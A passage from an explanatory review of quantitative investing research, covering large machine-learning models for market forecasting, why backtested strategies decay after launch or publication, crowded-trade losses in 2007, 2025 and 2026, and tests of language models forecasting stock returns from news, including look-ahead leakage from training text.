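Their reply also discusses limits to learning, meaning the gap between how predictable returns are and how much of that predictability a model can learn from the available data. Chen, Kelly and Malamud estimated this gap in the work described earlier. If the gap were large, poor forecasts wouldn't prove that returns are unpredictable, but it would also be hard to believe that 12 months of data were enough to learn how to predict them.

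### Comparison with the historical average

Guo and colleagues tested whether the large model beats a forecast that needs no predictors, the average return over the previous 12 months. They turned each forecast into a trading strategy as Kelly, Malamud and Zhou did. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios. All three versions of the large model have 12,000 features and the penalty that performed best in the original study.

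| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Large model with an intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Original large model, without an intercept | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Original large model, with centred predictors | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With an intercept, the large model produced nearly the same trades as the 12-month average. The correlation between their profits was 0.97, and the model's out-of-sample R² was practically zero. This fits Nagel's explanation, since a trader who buys more after a year of high returns is following a trend.

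The original model did equally well without an intercept because its features could serve as one. Suppose a feature stays close to 2 throughout the year and the market's average return is 1% a month. A weight of 0.5 on that feature adds about 1% to every forecast, as an intercept would. Centring a feature means subtracting its average over the training months, which leaves a feature like this close to zero, so it can no longer act as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, most of the performance disappeared.

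In another test, they kept the returns but took the predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, so a forecast for 1990 might use economic data from the 1950s. They did this 100 times, and each month they chose the penalty that would have worked best on the latest return. The model with the correct data had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, and about two-thirds of the models with the wrong data did better. Nearly all the models with the wrong data scored between 0.42 and 0.44, so the predictors made hardly any difference.

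Part of the reason is that this procedure shrank the models severely. It selected the largest available penalty in almost half of all months, and the median model had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. A single month's return is a very noisy basis for choosing a penalty, so a better method might have preserved more of any signal.

The results for the original model are less clear-cut than those for the version with an intercept. Its profits had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the 12-month average. After adjustment for both the market and the average, its remaining profit had a t-statistic of 1.81, slightly below the usual threshold. Kelly and Malamud had complained that Nagel's momentum rule was an unfair benchmark because he designed it after seeing how the large model behaved. The historical average avoids this problem, because economists have used it as a benchmark for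 decades, but it explains less of what the original model did.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard predictors lack real forecasting power, even in a flexible model. Their evidence is strong for these predictors and short training periods. They don't claim that expected market returns are constant, and they leave open whether models designed for changing relationships could do better.

### When the relationship changes

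A short training period may help by excluding old data, which may describe relationships that no longer hold. But relationships can also change between the training period and the forecast, and extra parameters don't protect against that. Coqueret and Laguerre show that the error from such a change adds to the errors from noise and missing predictors. They also repeated the original strategy over separate 15-year periods. It returned an average of about 0.5% a month in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019, compared with 4% over the whole sample. These returns depend on how much the strategy borrows, so the differences between periods matter more than the levels. An investor who started in 1975 could reasonably have given up on the strategy long before its returns improved.

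The results also depended on the bandwidth, a setting that controls how sharply the features respond to changes in the predictors. Larger bandwidths made performance more consistent but moved the average return closer to zero.

In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) works out how large a shrinkage penalty a model with random features needs to beat a forecast of zero. The weaker the signal, the higher the penalty must be, and below a certain penalty the model can't beat zero however strong the signal is. If the signal weakens after training, models with more features lose more relative accuracy. When Laguerre set the penalty high enough to allow for a weaker signal, the market forecasts produced better portfolios than a simple short-term reversal strategy. This suggests that large models can help forecast the market, but only if the penalty is chosen to allow for the signal weakening.

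### Why individual stocks are a better case

The US market as a whole provides one return a month, or about 1,100 since 1926. Individual stocks provide thousands of returns every month, and a model can compare companies with each other as well as with their own past. Kelly's presentation describes a model that applies random features to 130 characteristics of US companies, using returns from 1963 to 2021. Performance again improved as the number of features grew. Kelly says complex models roughly double the out-of-sample performance of existing models in standard problems like these.

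Nagel finds this evidence more convincing than the market forecasts. With 12 months of training data, the stock model has the same weakness, because the closest match for a company today is usually the same company a month or two ago. With 360 months, it can find companies from decades earlier that had similar characteristics and learn how their shares performed. The market model did best with 12 months, but the stock model did substantially better with 360 than with 12, as we would expect if it was learning something.

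Stocks tend to move together, so thousands of stocks don't provide thousands of independent observations. Nagel therefore expects the limited length of market history to constrain stock-level models too, including neural networks like those of Gu, Kelly and Xiu.

Kelly also presents results separately for companies of different sizes, from the largest to the smallest, and argues that the benefit of complexity doesn't depend on stocks that are hard to trade. That would remove one of the main objections to the early neural network results. High turnover would still be expensive, so the model would also need to account for trading costs.

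## How much of a backtest survives live trading?

Strategies usually earn much less in live trading than in their backtests, often less than half as much. Overfitting is one possible cause. Competitors may also have copied the strategy, its sellers may have launched it after an unusually good period, or the market may have changed.

### 1,726 strategies before and after launch

Banks and asset managers sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other large investors, and advertise each one with a backtest. Liu compared results before and after launch for 1,726 of these strategies, which ten institutions launched between 2009 and 2025. The average strategy had a 13.7-year backtest and 5.6 years of live results.

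Liu rescaled every return to a volatility of 10% a year so that strategies wouldn't look better just for taking more risk. On this scale, a yearly return of 4% means a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

| Period compared | Yearly return before launch | Yearly return after launch | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months on each side | 3.6% | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| Twelve months on each side | 4.1% | 1.0% | −3.1 |

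Currency strategies did especially badly, gaining 3.4% in the six months before launch and losing 1.1% in the six months after. Interest-rate strategies showed no significant decline over either period.

Part of the decline is due to chance, as good luck before launch gives way to worse luck afterwards. Each extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with a further 0.80 points of decline afterwards, but in Liu's simulations chance alone produced 0.70 to 0.74 points. The difference is statistically significant but small.

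Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data, and reports that the firm has no financial interest in the strategies. The returns leave out transaction costs, so investors earned less than the table shows. The data also leave out strategies that the institutions tested but never launched. Liu therefore treats the measured decline as a minimum, but the omission could also make the decline look too large, because institutions probably reject strategies with weak backtests, so the ones they launch are more likely to have had lucky backtests.

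### Does a better backtest predict better results?

In Liu's data, a better backtest predicted only a slightly better live return. Each extra percentage point of return in the year before launch predicted 0.137 points more in the first live year. If one strategy's return before launch was 10 points higher than another's, its expected live return was about 1.4 points higher.

Liu then measured live returns relative to the average of other strategies of the same type, such as momentum strategies, and the 0.137 fell to 0.034. Relative to market indexes, it was 0.025. Liu concludes that a good backtest mostly reflects good conditions for that type of strategy, not the skill behind the individual strategy.

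The fall from 0.137 to 0.034 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The 0.137 already comes from comparing strategies of the same type launched in the same year, which removes much of what they have in common. Liu also rescaled live returns to 10% volatility for the 0.137 but not for the 0.034. For strategies with 5% volatility, dropping the rescaling would by itself halve the number.

Liu also tested whether launch timing matters by measuring how much better than usual each type of strategy had done in the year before a launch. Strategies in the lowest fifth on this measure improved by about 0.8 points after launch, while those in the two highest fifths declined by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. We would expect this gap if sellers launched strategies after good periods that then ended.

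However, the averages for each fifth are imprecise, and Liu's regressions don't clearly support them. Among strategies of the same type and launch year, conditions before launch had no significant effect on the decline, though this is a weak test because those strategies faced similar conditions. When Liu measured the decline relative to peers, the effect was significant but seems to be the opposite of what the averages suggest. Liu defines the change as the live return minus the backtest return, so the positive coefficient of 0.716 means that strategies launched in hot conditions declined less relative to their peers. Liu interprets it as meaning they declined more.

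Liu proposes subtracting 5 points from the expected return for every standard deviation by which conditions at launch were hotter than normal. A strategy that returned 12% before launch, and launched in conditions 1.5 standard deviations hotter than normal, would have an expected live return of 0.137 × 12 − 5 × 1.5, or about −5.9%. This deduction looks too large. If conditions are normally distributed, the hottest and coldest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so even a gap of 5.3 points implies a deduction of only about 2 points per standard deviation.

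Liu found it easier to predict which backtests were inflated than which strategies would lose money. Liu trained a model on earlier launches and tested it on later strategies designed to earn steady returns. Given one strategy that went on to decline severely and one that didn't, the model assigned the declining strategy a higher risk score 81% of the time. Given one that lost money and one that didn't, it scored the losing strategy as riskier 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

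Liu couldn't see how many versions of each strategy the sellers had tried, but Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had such data for *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*. They examined 888 algorithms written by users of Quantopian, a website where anyone could design and test trading strategies, and compared each backtest with at least six months of results on later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run, the larger the gap between the backtest and the later results, which is unusually direct evidence of overfitting. A machine learning model that used many features of the backtests, including volatility and the largest loss, explained 17% of the variation.

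### Published predictors before and after publication

Academic predictors of stock returns make it easier to separate overfitting from competition, because several years usually pass between the end of the researchers' data and publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this gap to study 97 predictors. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks that the original research favoured and short selling the opposite fifth.

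| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's data | 0.58% |
| After those data ended, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

After allowing for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's sample and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some investors probably read drafts and began trading before publication. They attribute the additional decline of 32 percentage points to trading by investors who learned about the predictors from the research.

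Other evidence supports this explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks involved, and short selling increased in those predicted to perform poorly. Once a predictor was published, its returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as if the same investors were now trading on all of them. Returns fell less among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where competitors find it harder to exploit a pattern.

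Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and dropped those with a Sharpe ratio below 0.3 in the original period. The remaining strategies' Sharpe ratios fell by an average of 43% after publication, the decline mentioned earlier. They then looked for characteristics that could have predicted which strategies would decline most.

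Publication year was the best predictor of how much a strategy's Sharpe ratio declined, explaining 30% of the variation. Each later year of publication added 5 percentage points to the expected decline, measured as a percentage of the original Sharpe ratio. Measures of overfitting explained another 15%. Strategies declined more if their formulas involved more than two operations or if their original profits depended on a few stocks. Measures of how easily competitors could trade a strategy added almost nothing.

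Liu attributes most of the 43% to overfitting, but Falck and colleagues are more cautious. The effect of publication year is consistent with both overfitting and competition, since over time researchers may have searched harder for patterns and hedge funds may have copied them faster. The decline began about a year and a half before publication, when drafts were probably circulating, but Falck and colleagues doubt that competition could fully explain such a rapid drop.

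### Telling the causes apart

The timing of a decline is the best clue to its cause.

| Cause | When the decline starts | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | As soon as the data used for the design end | Larger declines after many trials or with complicated rules |
| Competitors | When other traders discover the signal | More trading in the same stocks, and similar strategies moving together |
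| Launch timing | Around the launch | Older strategies of the same type do worse too |
| Regime change | At a date unrelated to launch or publication | Other strategies that rely on the same relationship fail, and may later recover |

Liu found that performance dropped suddenly at launch on average, which fits overfitting or launch timing better than gradual copying by competitors. To check whether institutions launched each strategy at its own peak, Liu compared its return just before launch with its returns in random months from the previous three years. The returns before launch were no higher than usual. So if the institutions timed their launches well, they were responding to the success of a whole type of strategy.

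Liu found no sign that strategies declined more when institutions launched many others of the same type in the same year. This is a weak test of competition, because a single strategy may attract more money than 20 others combined.

Several causes usually act at once. The following illustration starts with a backtest that returned 15% a year above the risk-free rate with 10% volatility, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The first and third reductions are loosely based on McLean and Pontiff's estimates, and the other two are invented.

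| Cause | Assumption | Yearly return left | Sharpe ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The backtest is accurate | 15.0% | 1.50 |
| Overfitting | A quarter of the return was luck | 11.3% | 1.13 |
| Launch timing | Unusually good conditions added 2 points a year | 9.3% | 0.93 |
| Competitors | They take two-fifths of what remains | 5.6% | 0.56 |
| Regime change | The signal works only two-thirds of the time | 3.7% | 0.37 |

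Trading costs would reduce the return further. The strategy still makes money on average, but an investor who borrowed heavily because of the 1.5 could suffer serious losses.

The investor would also find it hard to tell whether a poor year was just bad luck. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so even a strategy whose true ratio was still 1.5 would score below 0.37 in about one year out of eight.

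### Can a model adapt when the market changes?

One response to regime change is to build a model that detects market conditions and adjusts its forecasts. Sarkar tested such a model, a neural network that divides its inputs into 11 groups, such as momentum and volatility. Part of the network summarises recent market conditions and gives each group a weight, called a gate. The gates are supposed to change which past days the network weights most heavily.

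The gates had almost no effect. In a version trained on Apple's shares, the smallest gate averaged 0.078 and the largest 0.105, while 11 equal gates would each be 0.091. One reason was that the network multiplied the gates by a second set of 11 weights, and each set added up to 1. When all the values in both sets are equal, each product is 1/121 and the 11 products add up to only 1/11, so the gates have a much weaker effect than intended. Correcting this flaw made the effect about 12 times as strong, but the forecasts didn't improve.

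On S&P 500 stocks from 2016 to 2022, the gated network's forecasts of 21-day returns had an information coefficient of 0.033, compared with 0.032 for an ordinary network of the same general kind. In the final test on 2023 to 2025, both coefficients were about −0.02.

Sarkar also tried six methods of learning when to trust each of several forecasting models, and none did better than weighting the models equally. For five-day returns, equal weighting had an information coefficient of 0.021, while giving more weight to the models that had done best over the last 63 trading days produced −0.005. Recent success was a poor guide because the models that had just done well tended to do worse next.

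Some relationships seem to have changed between the two periods. Buying stocks that had risen over the past year would have lost money in 2016 to 2022, but this signal had a positive information coefficient afterwards, though the later figures are too imprecise to rule out luck. Sarkar points out that a few large technology companies led the market in 2023 and 2024. The tendency of recent losers to rebound more strongly in turbulent markets was clear in the first period but not significant in the second. A trader who had built a model to exploit it may have been relying on a pattern that no longer held.

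Lee (2026), in *Predicting Factor Decay*, tried to predict when a relationship would disappear. The study used daily data from 1990 to 2024 on 30 relationships in which one stock factor's past returns might help predict another's. In cross-validation, the model scored 0.93 at ranking the relationships by how soon they would fade, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it correctly predicted whether a relationship would fade for only six of the ten it hadn't seen. Only seven of the 30 relationships faded, so always predicting "no decay" would have been right for 23 of them.

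In Lee's data, the strongest relationships were the most likely to fade. This could mean competitors exploit strong signals first, but overfitting would produce the same pattern, because a relationship that looks strong partly by luck will look weaker later.

Lee also tested ways to identify the current regime from daily data. One method took an average of 6.6 days to detect a change and classified only 48% of days correctly. Labelling every day "normal" would have been right on about 54% of days over the whole period.

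A third approach is to look for settings that work reasonably well in every regime, which removes the need to detect regimes. Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, tuned several models on about 300 large American stocks so that their simulated trading did well in three market periods. The best result came from combining a tree-based model with a neural network. The combination returned 51% in simulated trading in 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.44. Its profits were almost unrelated to the overall market, and its signals were better than chance in all four quarters.

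This is more encouraging than Sarkar's results, but it covers only one year. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have a measured ratio of 2.44 or higher in about one year out of 13. Four quarters of one year are also a narrow test of whether a model can handle new conditions. Le Grice dropped companies with missing prices, so the sample may leave out some that failed or disappeared, which could make the results look better.

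### When a signal fades before anyone can confirm it

A signal may stop working before a trader has gathered strong evidence for it. Bonacorsi (2026), in *Certified Alpha Capacity*, calculates how long a signal has to last for a trader to be able to confirm it. The calculation assumes that the signal's strength falls by half over a fixed period, its half-life. It also assumes that the trader wants at most a 5% chance of approving a worthless signal and a 90% chance of approving a real one.

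If a signal never faded, the evidence would keep growing, since the t-statistic rises with the square root of time. A fading signal contributes less evidence each year, so the total it can ever provide is limited. For a single signal with an initial yearly Sharpe ratio of S, the shortest half-life that provides enough evidence is:

minimum half-life in years = 1.386 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ S² = 11.9 ÷ S²

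The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the 5% and 90% requirements. If the trader tests many candidates, the first number must be larger to guard against lucky results, so the signal has to last longer.

| Signals tested | Initial Sharpe ratio of 1 | Initial Sharpe ratio of 2 | Initial Sharpe ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 29.0 years | 7.2 years | 3.2 years |
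| 1,000 | 37.1 years | 9.3 years | 4.1 years |

These half-lives are bare minimums, because at exactly the minimum the trader would need all the evidence the signal ever produces and would have nothing left to trade. High-frequency traders can use signals that fade much faster. With an initial Sharpe ratio of 10, a single signal needs a half-life of only about six weeks.

Checking the evidence early can preserve more of a signal's value. Bonacorsi considers a signal that provides about 1% more evidence than the minimum. A trader who tests it only once, when the required evidence has accumulated, keeps about 1% of its total value on average. A trader who also checks halfway through, and starts trading if the evidence is already very strong, keeps about 18%.

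The calculation assumes that the trader knows how fast the signal fades, which is usually uncertain. It also treats the decision as all or nothing, but a trader can start with a small position and increase it as evidence accumulates. This carries a greater risk of trading on a worthless signal but lets the trader use a good one before it fades.

### August 2007

A strategy whose forecasts are still sound can also lose heavily if many other funds hold the same positions and have to sell at the same time. During the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative stock funds had far larger losses than ever before. *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*, a Risk.net report from the time, lists AQR, Barclays Global Investors, DE Shaw and Goldman Sachs among the firms that told investors of significant losses.

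*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that quantitative funds' losses that month began when at least one large fund or trading desk quickly liquidated its portfolio, probably because lenders demanded more collateral or managers wanted to reduce risk. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold short a similar amount of others so that general market moves would hardly affect them. This did not protect them when another fund closed the same positions.

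Suppose a fund with £100 million of capital has bought £800 million of shares and sold short another £800 million, so its positions total 16 times its capital. A rival with the same positions is forced to close them, which pushes the shares they own down by 1% and the shares they have shorted up by 1%. The fund loses £8 million on each side, a total of 16% of its capital, even if the overall market doesn't move. To bring its positions back to 16 times its remaining £84 million, it has to close about £256 million of them, which pushes prices further in the same direction and hurts the next fund.

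In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to reconstruct what happened. They identified a brief sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They concluded that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers for the shares that funds were selling.

The best evidence for forced selling is that Khandani and Lo's simulated high-frequency market-making strategy lost heavily during the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after it. If the strategy had stopped working, we would expect it to keep doing badly. But their simulations of slower strategies suggest that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

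A backtest does little to reveal this danger, because it can show how a strategy would have performed on past prices but not what would have happened if dozens of other funds had been trading the same strategy with borrowed money.

### Fund losses in 2025 and 2026

The losses of summer 2025 were much smaller. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that Qube Research & Technologies' main fund lost 4.5% in July and Engineers Gate lost more than 4%, although both were still up for the year. According to Morgan Stanley, quantitative funds recovered about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month.

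MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* found that several stock factors, including one for heavily shorted stocks, gained sharply between 1 June and 25 July. The moves were about twice as large as MSCI's risk model had predicted, or more. Some of them, including the one in heavily shorted stocks, reversed in late July, around when the funds began to recover. That fits crowded trading better than a lasting failure of the forecasts, but a partial recovery over one week is much weaker evidence than the trade records from 2007.

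In summer 2026, a reversal in AI-related shares caused another round of losses. Quantitative funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. The funds lost a quarter of their profit for the year to date, but only about 3% of their value. The losses came mainly from positions that many funds shared, according to Hedgeweek's *AI led market reversal hits quant hedge funds as crowded trades unravel*.

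The rest of July was also bad for popular trades. Goldman's list of the stocks hedge funds most commonly own had its worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs Flags Historic Underperformance for Hedge Funds in July*. Funds also reduced their positions at one of the fastest rates in a decade. The list covers hedge funds of all kinds, so it doesn't measure the losses of quantitative funds in particular. Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in the same month, but that doesn't prove it held the same positions.

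Crowding probably made the 2026 losses worse, but the forecasts may have been wrong too. Investors might have sold AI shares because they had lowered their expectations for those companies. If so, there would have been no reason to expect prices to return to their June levels, and a fund that had bet on further gains would have lost money even if no other fund had made the same bet.

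## Can language models forecast prices from text?

Language models can usually classify a headline correctly as good or bad news for a company, and share prices have tended to drift in the same direction for a day or two afterwards. But most of the price move happens before anyone can trade on the model's output, and the remaining profit has shrunk since 2021. Tests on old news can also overstate a model's forecasting accuracy, because its training text may describe what happened next.

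### From headline to position

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A trading program sends it a headline, a company filing or the transcript of a call with investors, and asks whether the news is good or bad for the share price. The program turns the answer into a score, such as 1 for good, 0 for uncertain and −1 for bad, and a trading rule turns the scores into positions. If 40 stocks have good scores and 20 have bad ones, a fund might buy £25,000 of each of the 40 and sell short £50,000 of each of the 20. It then has £1 million on each side, so its gains and losses from movements of the whole market roughly cancel out.

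Another method converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fits a conventional forecasting model to embeddings and past returns. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also covers teams of models that trade together and systems that treat price histories as text. Zhang and Zhang warn that sentiment scores are fragile, and that some apparent skill is really the extra return investors get for holding shares that are hard to sell.

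Subscribers to a news service all receive a headline at nearly the same time, so a trader can gain only by interpreting it better or sooner than others. In December 2023, the American health insurer Cigna gave up its attempt to buy a rival, Humana, and announced a large purchase of its own shares. A commercial scoring system rated the headline as positive for Humana. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated it as negative, because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium that a buyer would have paid. A better reading gives a trader a forecast that others lack, but only until they use the same model.

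### The ChatGPT headline study

The Humana example comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), the best-known test of the idea. They told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and answer "YES" for good news, "NO" for bad news or "UNKNOWN". The latest version of the study covers 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. The training text for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have contained the outcomes.

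The table shows how much better stocks with good scores did than stocks with bad ones.

| When the news came out | Before a trader could act on the score | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 3.06% | 0.34% |
| During trading hours | 4.44% | 0.50% |

For both kinds of news, about 90% of the difference came too early to trade on. The overnight strategy buys and sells at the market's opening, when prices already reflect most of the news. For news during trading hours, the first column covers the period from the previous day's close until 15 minutes after the headline, so it may include price moves from before the headline.

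GPT-4 was very good at predicting the first reaction to news. Its scores predicted the right direction for the overnight portfolio as a whole on 93% of days, compared with 58% for the drift that followed. Prices adjusted almost immediately to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but kept drifting after news about company insiders' share dealings, dividends and healthcare conferences.

Speed still matters when trading on the drift, but a delay has to last hours to lose much of the profit. When news came out during trading hours, a score one step higher predicted an extra return of 0.19% between 15 minutes after the headline and that day's close, and another 0.12% by the next day's close. A trader who waited until the first close would miss about three-fifths of that gain. Between one minute and 15 minutes after the headline, the score predicted no significant gain, which suggests most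 of the first reaction was over within a minute.

The overnight strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs, but it replaced nearly all its positions every day. Daily turnover was about 1.9 times the money on each side, so a cost of 10 basis points for each purchase and later sale took about 19 of the 34 basis points the strategy earned per day. At 20 basis points, it lost money. About three-quarters of the gain came from selling short after bad news, and the drift was much stronger in small companies, whose shares are often expensive to borrow. The cost tests include commissions and price impact but not borrowing fees.

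Results also worsened as the data grew. In an earlier version of the study, with data only up to December 2022, Lopez-Lira and Tang reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.8 and a total gain of 50% even at a cost of 25 basis points per trade. The later version breaks performance down by period. The last column gives the approximate standard error for a period of that length.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Standard error |
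|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The decline is probably real, though the first and last periods are too short to measure its size. Assuming the strategy's volatility stayed the same, a ratio of 1.22 means a gain of about 14 basis points a day, and a trading cost of just over 7 basis points would remove it. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices adjusted faster as more investors used language models. In an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the simplest version of the strategy had probably already stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets.

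Larger models did better in the study. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, and older models such as GPT-2 had negative ratios. Part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 came from diversification rather than better reading of the headlines. Their average daily returns were fairly close, at 0.34% for GPT-4 and 0.29% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 labelled so few headlines as bad that it sold short only about six stocks a day, compared with 20 for GPT-4.

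GPT-4 also beat embedding-based forecasting models trained on past returns. The better of these had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news. On the smaller sample of news from trading hours, it had a ratio of 1.71, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4. Neither method was fully tuned, but the result suggests that a model that already understands language can help when there are few past returns to learn from.

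### When the model remembers what happened

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Newspapers wrote about this for months. A model whose training text includes those articles may label the original headline "good" because it has learned the outcome, and a backtest would count that as a successful forecast. This is look-ahead leakage through training text, and researchers can't remove it by cleaning their price data.

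Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a simple way to measure it. They gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall adds the probabilities of the two definite answers:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

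If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.3, "down" 0.1 and "unknown" 0.6, its recall is 0.4. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" alone a probability of about 0.9999. Average recall was clearly above zero for the years covered by the training text, which ended in December 2023, and fell to almost zero after that.

Gao and colleagues then repeated the headline test on news from the training period. On average, a score one step higher predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation above average, the effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. They found a similar but smaller pattern when the model used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending.

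High recall might partly reflect dramatic events, and headlines that follow such events could be more informative even to a model with no memory of them. The link between recall and accuracy disappeared in 2024, as we would expect if memory caused it, but so little recall remained that the test could hardly have found a link. The strongest evidence for memory is that the direction the model gave from a name and date alone, with no headline, predicted actual returns with a t-statistic of 3.53.

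### Keeping the future out of the test

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff, even when told to respect the historical date. Embeddings also contained memorised information.

Hiding company names and dates is also unreliable, because models can often work them out from the rest of the text. For example, "A camera company announced a loan to make drug ingredients" still identifies Kodak. Masking can also remove useful context, such as the company's size. A £50 million contract could transform a small company but barely matter to a large one. If returns fall after masking, the model may have lost this context rather than its memory of what happened next, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of leakage.

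The surest way to prevent a model from recalling outcomes is to test it only on events after its training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no recall of such events. But each new model starts with no usable test data, and by the time several years of data have built up, traders have moved on to newer models.

Another method, which takes more computing, is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve small models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, whose training text ended in successive years from 2013 to 2024. They scored the headlines for about 61,000 company-days, each with a model whose text ended before the year of the news. Then they scored all the headlines again with the newest model, whose text covered most of the outcomes. They did the same with PIT, a larger family of date-limited models from another team.

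| Model | Sharpe ratio without future text | With future text | Fall when future text is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 | 12% |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 | 4% |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 | 41% |

Leakage raised all three results, but the two stronger models kept most of their performance without it. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no consistent pattern and forecast poorly.

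Yan and colleagues also report that each standard deviation of the extra information in the newer model's scores was associated with 26.4 basis points of next-day return. They attribute this to leakage, but some of it would probably appear without leakage. Two models make different errors on the same headline, so adding a second model's score usually improves a forecast even if neither model was trained on later data. The direct comparison in the table is therefore easier to interpret.

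The headlines behind the high Sharpe ratios go back to 2014, when few if any traders had language models that could interpret news. Lopez-Lira and Tang's results suggest that the opportunity was much smaller by 2024, so the ratios don't show that a 1.3-billion-parameter model could earn such returns today.

### Live trading in 2025 and 2026

In a live test, the model makes its forecast before the outcome occurs. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, ran one on the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest American companies. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the newest version of an unnamed leading American AI model to search the web and rate each stock from −5 to 5. They simulated buying the 20 top-rated stocks at the next morning's opening price, in proportion to company size, and replacing them a day later.

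The portfolio gained about 50% in nine months, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while the index gained about 26%. After adjustment for six common factors, including the overall market and momentum, the portfolio earned 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that return.

Chen and Pu's result is the most encouraging evidence that a language model can still find profitable trades, but its t-statistic is below the 3 that Harvey and colleagues recommend for new factors. Chen and Pu also collected ratings for six horizons and tried larger portfolios, whose advantage faded quickly. Across all the stocks, the correlation between the one-day rating and the next day's return was zero to two decimal places.

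Weighting by company size may have made the result depend on a few stocks. If the top 20 included one company worth $4 trillion and 19 worth $50 billion each, the largest would make up about 81% of the portfolio. A few correct bets on giant technology companies could then look like skill at choosing among a thousand stocks.

The lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is clear, while companies play down bad news and social media adds noise. But Lopez-Lira and Tang found that most of their profit came from bad news. This may be because their sample included many small companies, whose stocks are harder to short and whose prices take longer to reflect bad news.

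Alpha Architect, a site for investment professionals, describes a test that added ChatGPT's judgements to a momentum strategy. The researchers chose among 512 combinations of settings using data from October 2019 to December 2023, and kept January 2024 to March 2025 for the final test. The model's training text ended in October 2023. Over the whole period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.69 with ChatGPT's judgements and 0.57 without them, but most of that period overlaps with both the training text and the search for settings. Only the last 15 months are a fair test, and that is too short a period to confirm an improvement of 0.12.

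### Why a three-month contest settles little

A live test rules out leakage, but its results can still be due to luck. Chen and Pu's Sharpe ratio of 2.43 is based on about nine months of returns, so its standard error is roughly 1.15, and the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.7.

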